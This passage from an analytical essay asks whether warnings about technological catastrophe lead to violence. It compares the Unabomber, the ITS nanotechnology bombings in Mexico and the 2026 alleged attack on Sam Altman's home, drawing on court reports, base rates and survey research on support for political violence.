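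This is the strongest evidence that technologists' own warnings reached people who then used violence. At the time, io9's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs* answered those who dismissed grey goo as science fiction by noting that ITS had relied on scientists' statements rather than novels. ITS itself stressed that the scenario came from a great American scientist and that opponents of technology had not made it up.

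But people cite an eminent scientist in this way to convince sceptics, so the citation is weak evidence of how they came to their own beliefs. ITS also used its other authorities to persuade. Americas Quarterly found that the group quoted the Nobel laureate Harold Kroto on napalm and the atomic bomb but cut the part where he credited science with computers and mobile phones. ITS cited the neuroscientist Gary Small on the harms of heavy internet use but left out the benefits. Given how selectively it used these sources, the group had probably made up its mind before reading them. Jack Levin, a criminologist quoted by Physics Today, thought that such bombers write manifestos mainly to justify themselves and to look like heroes, though he was describing a type of offender and had no special knowledge of ITS.

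Drexler had publicly backed away from grey goo by 2004, seven years before the bombs. In a comment on a nanotechnology journal's website, he called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his first book, and said that even those statements rested on ideas that were obsolete within a few years. His account is a little generous to the book, which did contain the line about reducing the biosphere to dust. Still, anyone following his views in 2011 would have known they had changed. ITS presented the 1986 version as a "realistic scenario" and described Drexler as "highly shaken".

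### Why Mexico, and why nanotechnology

Phillips points to local conditions to explain why the bombs went off in Mexico. Drexler's and Joy's warnings can't explain the location, because engineers everywhere could read them. The Mexican government had made nanotechnology a strategic sector in 2002, and dozens of public institutes had signed agreements with foreign institutions, companies and the military. Over roughly the same decade, according to Mexican intelligence, eco-anarchist groups were blowing up bank machines to protest the country's economic and political system. Around 2008 some of them turned to anarcho-primitivism, the view that people should dismantle industrial civilisation. Mexico's drug wars had also killed about 55,000 people since 2006. Miguel Méndez Rojas, a nanotechnologist in Puebla, also cited poverty and widespread ignorance of science.

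If ITS came out of those groups, its members may have been using explosives before they took an interest in nanotechnology. Like Kaczynski's case, that would favour the targeting claim over the frequency claim. But it wouldn't explain why ITS became willing to maim people. Jorge Lofredo, an expert on armed movements, told Fox News that the earlier blasts in Mexico City were small and that the bombers had tried to avoid injuring anyone. Neither a research boom nor a violent country explains why so few others made the same move to maiming people. A belief in looming extinction could have made the difference, but nobody has shown that it did.

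Phillips also links the same loose network of anti-civilisation anarchists to an attempted bombing of an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich in 2010 and the shooting of a nuclear engineer in Italy in 2012. He suggests that nanotechnology attracted these groups largely as a symbol of modern science out of control. This reading fits the first ITS communiqué, in April 2011, in which the group described the field as the furthest point that human-centred progress had reached.

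### The peaceful critics

Some Mexican scientists blamed moderate campaigners for stoking the fear. Their main example was ETC Group, a small non-profit based in Ottawa, which held roughly the position that PauseAI does now. It wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. It argued mainly from the lack of toxicology studies and regulation, but it had also warned of grey goo and of hybrids of living and non-living matter that would be hard to control. Méndez Rojas complained that ETC promoted beliefs rather than facts. Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist whose laboratory had been burned by arsonists in September 2011, did not blame ETC, but she feared that extremists would use its views to support their acts.

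Silvia Ribeiro, ETC's Latin America director, told Phillips that ETC had no links to ITS and had publicly condemned it. She called the bombings a "sick development" and said they helped the nanotechnology industry by reducing the debate to "Do you want nanotech or the bomb?" As a campaigner, she had an interest in saying this, but her complaint gives some support to people in AI safety who expect violence to discredit their cause.

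Xoconostle's fear was reasonable, but ITS took the idea of grey goo directly from Drexler and Joy, whose words had been in print for more than a decade. Gentler language from ETC in 2011 would not have changed that, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent attacks by getting today's AI campaigners to soften their language. Extreme views were also rare among nanotechnology's critics. Barbara Harthorn, who was tracking 125 environmental groups worldwide, said most of them kept to questions of health and safety.

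### Was preventing a catastrophe ever the aim?

io9 took it for granted that ITS hoped to prevent grey goo by killing and injuring researchers. The communiqué gives surprisingly little support for this. Joy had proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research, and ITS replied that it would be useless, because if some scientists walked away on moral grounds others would carry on. The same must be true when a scientist leaves because of a bomb. On its own account, then, what ITS was doing could not avert the disaster it described. Yudkowsky argues in much the same way that attacks on AI companies would be futile, but ITS went ahead regardless.

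ITS wrote that it would firmly oppose even a vaccine that cured diabetes, arguing that the system keeps people healthy so that they will go on working and consuming. Someone worried mainly about runaway nanomachines would have no reason to oppose a safe vaccine. Grey goo was the most frightening of the group's many grievances. ITS objected to "Domination", meaning the control of people and wild nature by technology, and it made the same charge against Facebook.

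Within a few years the group had stopped claiming to save anyone. Kaczynski repudiated it in 2012, according to HSToday, and ITS gave up his hope of revolution. It declared war on "the human race" as well as on civilisation, denied any difference between the innocent and the guilty, and admitted it had no hope of winning. Torres-Soriano (2026), in *On the margins of terrorist propaganda*, calls this course a "path to misanthropy" and treats ITS as a "nihilistic exception" among terrorist groups. Anybody could sign a communiqué with the group's initials, so the later ones may not have come from the people who sent the first bombs, and their nihilism doesn't prove what those people wanted in 2011.

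Lubrano argues in *Stop the Machines* (2021) that apocalyptic thinking has set several anti-technology movements on a path of escalation. ITS fits that description, but people who expect an apocalypse can also welcome it. In 2011 ITS warned that artificial viruses might one day contaminate the whole world. When Covid-19 arrived, the group supported the pandemic because it damaged society, according to HSToday.

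## Attacks over AI compared with the precedents

Neither Kaczynski nor ITS is a good example of violence meant to avert a catastrophe. One suspect in the recent attacks and threats over AI comes much closer, if prosecutors are right about him.

### Three different grievances

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman and throwing a firebomb at his home before dawn on 10 April 2026. The firebomb set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The police who arrested him found a document whose first section was called "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly urged others to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors, and asked readers to join his movement,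 according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. He also wrote of "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

He faces two federal charges and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

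Fear of extinction was also the background to an earlier scare. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats allegedly made by Sam Kirchner, but no attack followed.

The Indianapolis shooting involved a different grievance. On 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". A person can make that demand without having any view on whether AI will kill everyone.

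Local disputes of this kind have since led to many threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). The threats count as intimidation, but an arrest at a meeting isn't evidence of violence. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that most violent rhetoric on the subject is aimed at the data centres themselves, though activists often direct vitriol at local officials too. It also reports Veilleux-Lepage's suggestion that attackers will turn to unprotected local officials as technology executives tighten their security. That may happen, but it doesn't easily explain the Indianapolis shooting, which came before the attack on Altman and the precautions that followed it.

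The grievance closest to Kaczynski's is hostility to technology itself. AlterNet, in a summary of reporting on anti-AI violence, mentions that police in Italy have arrested an alleged admirer of Kaczynski. Admiration is weak evidence of a motive, because he now has admirers on the left and the right who like quite different things about him.

Two of the four cases concern extinction, and only one of those involved an attack. The other two are a dispute over a building and an arrest in Italy, and neither suspect is known to believe that AI could cause human extinction. The evidence therefore doesn't support citing all four as the work of "doomers".

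### Where the likeness holds

Moreno-Gama allegedly feared extinction. Kaczynski's main complaint in 1995 was the loss of freedom and purpose, and he gave extinction more weight only in his later writing, although commentators often assume he had the same fear as Moreno-Gama. ITS came closer to that fear in 2011, when it warned that runaway machines would consume the living world, although it put the warning alongside complaints about Facebook and medicine. The analogy between feared outcomes therefore holds fairly well for ITS and poorly for Kaczynski, and it doesn't hold at all for the Indianapolis note.

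The comparison mostly fails on aims. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industry everywhere, and ITS would have opposed a vaccine for diabetes. AI-risk campaigners want to halt one technology and keep the rest, and the published parts of Moreno-Gama's alleged document are about AI companies and contain no call to end industrial society. But a narrower aim can make violence seem more likely to work. Kaczynski's revolution needed factories to close in every country at about the same time, which no individual could imagine bringing about alone. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so a frightened person might well imagine that killing a few executives would stop them. Yudkowsky counters this mistake by arguing that rivals and successors would carry on.

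The attackers differ even more in how they view human life. Kaczynski accepted that the collapse of industry would kill many people, and ITS eventually declared war on the human race, whereas someone who dreads extinction wants humanity to survive. Even the letter to Altman at the end of the alleged document contains an odd trace of this. Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman lived, he would take it as a sign from the divine "to redeem yourself". ITS had no interest in redeeming anyone by the time it had stopped distinguishing the innocent from the guilty. But valuing human life does not reliably prevent killing. A person can reason that one death is justified if it saves eight billion lives, a rationale that was never available to a group that despised humanity.

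Kaczynski defended his killings in the manifesto, ITS did the same in its communiqués, and Moreno-Gama allegedly called for murder in "Your Last Warning". These statements by attackers are alike, but the public warnings about AI differ from them because the best-known campaigners ask for treaties and reject attacks on people. The right precedent for those warnings is the work of Drexler and Joy, which ITS used even though neither man recommended bombing anyone. In both cases, someone had to add the claim that killing was permissible and would help. Critics who equate an extinction warning with Kaczynski's manifesto overlook that claim, which is the most important difference between the two.

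The last point of comparison is whether lawful remedies seem available to the attacker. Kaczynski thought reform was impossible, and ITS had no faith that scientists would restrain themselves. Opponents of data centres have much less reason to despair. New York has its moratorium, and Lubrano told The National that people harmed by progress "have all the rights to be involved in shaping it". Lawful remedies may seem further out of reach to someone who fears extinction. Yudkowsky proposes an international ban, which one city or state can't enact, and a person who thinks the end is close may feel there is no time for it. So the analogy could hold for how such a person sees the situation, even though campaigning on AI is legal. This is also a reason for care in responding to attacks. AlterNet reports that major AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts, and if this leads to surveillance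 of peaceful campaigners, more of them may conclude that lawful remedies are no longer available.

### How much the attack on Altman's home proves

Of the recent cases, this one best fits the argument from precedent. The suspect allegedly wrote about extinction, named the people he held responsible, crossed the country and attacked one of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says he emailed a version of the document to his former college the same day, so he seems to have wanted an audience. If the allegations are true, the case is strong evidence for the targeting claim, because a man who feared AI attacked the head of an AI company rather than an unrelated target.

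The frequency claim also requires that he would not have attacked anyone if he had never come across the idea that AI will end humanity. The two sides in court disagree about this. His lawyers said in April that he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case a property crime at best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness. She said she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News.

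Her denial looks weaker since the July hearing, where the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which means treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, though the defence was not then seeking diversion, ABC7 San Francisco reported. A qualifying diagnosis does not prove that he was psychotic on the night of 10 April, let alone that the illness caused the attack. A psychotic person can also plan, and may take a theme for his delusions from whatever he has been reading and pursue it with some care. If that happened here, the warnings would have supplied the theme, and nobody could say whether a different one would have led him to a different victim.

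As in Kaczynski's case, both sides have a stake in how Moreno-Gama's motives are explained. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and federal prosecutors have said they will treat the case as domestic terrorism if he meant to change public policy. The defence benefits if a jury sees him as a sick young man. Historians could eventually check what the lawyers said about Kaczynski against decades of his private journals. But the main public evidence about Moreno-Gama is a document he allegedly wrote for other people to read, and that kind of evidence proved the least reliable for Kaczynski and ITS.

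Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that investigators wanted to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. An accomplice would make it harder to explain the attack solely by one man's illness, but the call does not establish that he had one.

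He had reportedly been active on PauseAI's Discord server, where he would have encountered both warnings about AI and people who reject violence. If he did what prosecutors allege, that contact evidently did not restrain him. This is only weak evidence against PauseAI's claim that peaceful movements restrain frightened people, because the people they do restrain don't appear in criminal complaints.

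Moreno-Gama also reportedly took an interest in Luigi Mangione. That interest is another possible source for the idea that killing executives is acceptable, which makes it harder to blame AI-risk warnings alone. It also suggests an indirect connection to the Unabomber, whom Mangione described in his online review as "rightfully imprisoned" but also as a political revolutionary. The three men did not fear the same catastrophe, since Kaczynski hated industrial society, Mangione was angry about health insurance, and Moreno-Gama was afraid of AI. If Kaczynski influenced Moreno-Gama through Mangione, he may have passed on the belief that a serious enough grievance justifies killing.

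Jenkins asked for less heated rhetoric about AI and said nobody should come close to losing his life "over differences of opinion", according to KPRC (2026). The request is reasonable enough, but it assumes that rhetoric motivated the suspect, and her office has not yet proved a motive.

### What the counts imply

Even a fully documented case would be only one case, and nobody knows the base rate, because the number of people who fear AI and hurt nobody is unknown, though clearly large. If, for illustration, a million people seriously expected AI to cause human extinction, one attack would mean one attacker per million believers.

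The figure would also be very unstable. If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, a single observed attack is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks over the same period. The true rate could be several times higher than the observed one or many times lower. Nobody can detect a rise in the rate from numbers this small, however confident Krishnan or his critics are.

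The environmental movement has a much longer record, and many of its members also believed that a disaster was coming. In *"Eco-Terrorism"* (2017), Michael Loadenthal examined 11,562 illegal environmental and animal-rights incidents from 1973 to 2010. Four were fatal, or about one in 2,900. Kaczynski was responsible for three of them, but his place in the data is doubtful because his campaign did not grow out of the environmental movement. Excluding his attacks leaves one fatal attack among more than 11,500 incidents.

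This is good evidence that people can believe in catastrophe, repeatedly break the law because of that belief, and still not kill. The restraint is more striking because the count covers only illegal acts, leaving out the far larger number of environmentalists who never broke the law.

The record of animal-rights and radical environmental activism is a less exact guide to AI. Loadenthal counted incidents, not people, so a few saboteurs could account for many of them. Animal-rights activists mostly act over suffering that is already happening, so their restraint is weak evidence of how people who expect the end of the world would behave. Many radical environmentalists also held all life sacred, which gave them a non-tactical reason not to kill. Sabotage could also achieve part of what they wanted, since damaging a bulldozer spares some trees for a while. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that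 stopping a small part of AI research would save nobody. Most of his readers will take that as a reason to leave the laboratories alone, but someone determined to act could take it as a reason to do something more drastic.

Counting deaths also understates how many people tried to kill someone. Most of Kaczynski's bombs killed nobody, and neither the ITS bombs of 2011 nor the attack on Altman's home would appear in a list of fatal attacks. The series ends in 2010, so it excludes ITS.

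Deep Green Resistance is a harder test of the idea that violent words lead to violent acts. This radical environmental group wants to bring down industrial civilisation to save the planet and has openly defended lethal violence, but it has apparently never used any. It gave its supporters both a belief in catastrophe and permission to kill, which is more than AI-risk campaigners give their listeners, and even that seems not to have led to violence. The group is small, however, and the evidence is uncertain, because anyone who did act on its ideas would have had good reason to hide the connection.

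Cases like this are easy to leave out of a history of terrorism because nothing happened. They matter for work such as *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies that compares anti-AI violence with the ways new terrorist causes have emerged. A list of causes that produced terrorists can show how this happens, but estimating how often it happens requires including the causes that didn't. Even the causes that did are hard to list without the global database that Lubrano finds missing. The Miami Herald describes most opposition to AI as peaceful, with a small and growing share turning to intimidation. That is probably right, but without consistent records it is hard to separate growth in incidents from growth in the attention they get.

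### Approving of violence and committing it

Surveys and experiments cover far more people than criminal records do, but they measure opinions. Surveys can also greatly overstate support for violence, which Abrams's GNET article, citing a study of this type, linked to fear of technology. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people for *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). They described specific violent acts instead of vague ones and identified respondents who were not paying attention. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier research.

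Careless respondents distort correlations as well as totals. Someone who clicks at random will sometimes report both a strong fear and support for violence, and Westwood and his colleagues found that such answers inflated the links between support for violence and its supposed causes about fourfold. The association with fear of technology might be real, but it could be similarly inflated if the survey behind it did not screen these people out. Even an accurate measure of approval is a very poor predictor of action, because 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people, and almost none of them will ever attack anyone.

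Experiments can at least show whether language changes opinions. *Fueling the Fire* (Kalmoe 2014) reports two nationally representative survey experiments and a smaller local one, all run before the 2010 US midterm elections. Participants received one of two randomly assigned versions of the same political advertisements, one with mildly violent metaphors about fighting for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people who already had aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This fits the worry that a message harmless to most listeners may affect a few. It also lends some support to Mowshowitz's advice that campaigners stop calling developers "murderers".

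It offers much less support to Abrams, who wants speakers to avoid apocalyptic rhetoric, because a prediction that everyone will die is a different kind of language from a metaphor about fighting. The prediction might make violence seem justified, but it might also make people feel helpless or lead them to write to their representatives. No published experiment appears to have measured people's support for violence after showing them a warning about AI extinction. Researchers could easily run one by giving some participants a campaigner's warning, others an executive's prediction that AI will transform everything, and the rest a neutral text, and then asking them all about specific acts against AI companies. The comparison would help settle whether Abrams or Veilleux-Lepage is right about which message does more harm, at least in its effect on people's opinions.
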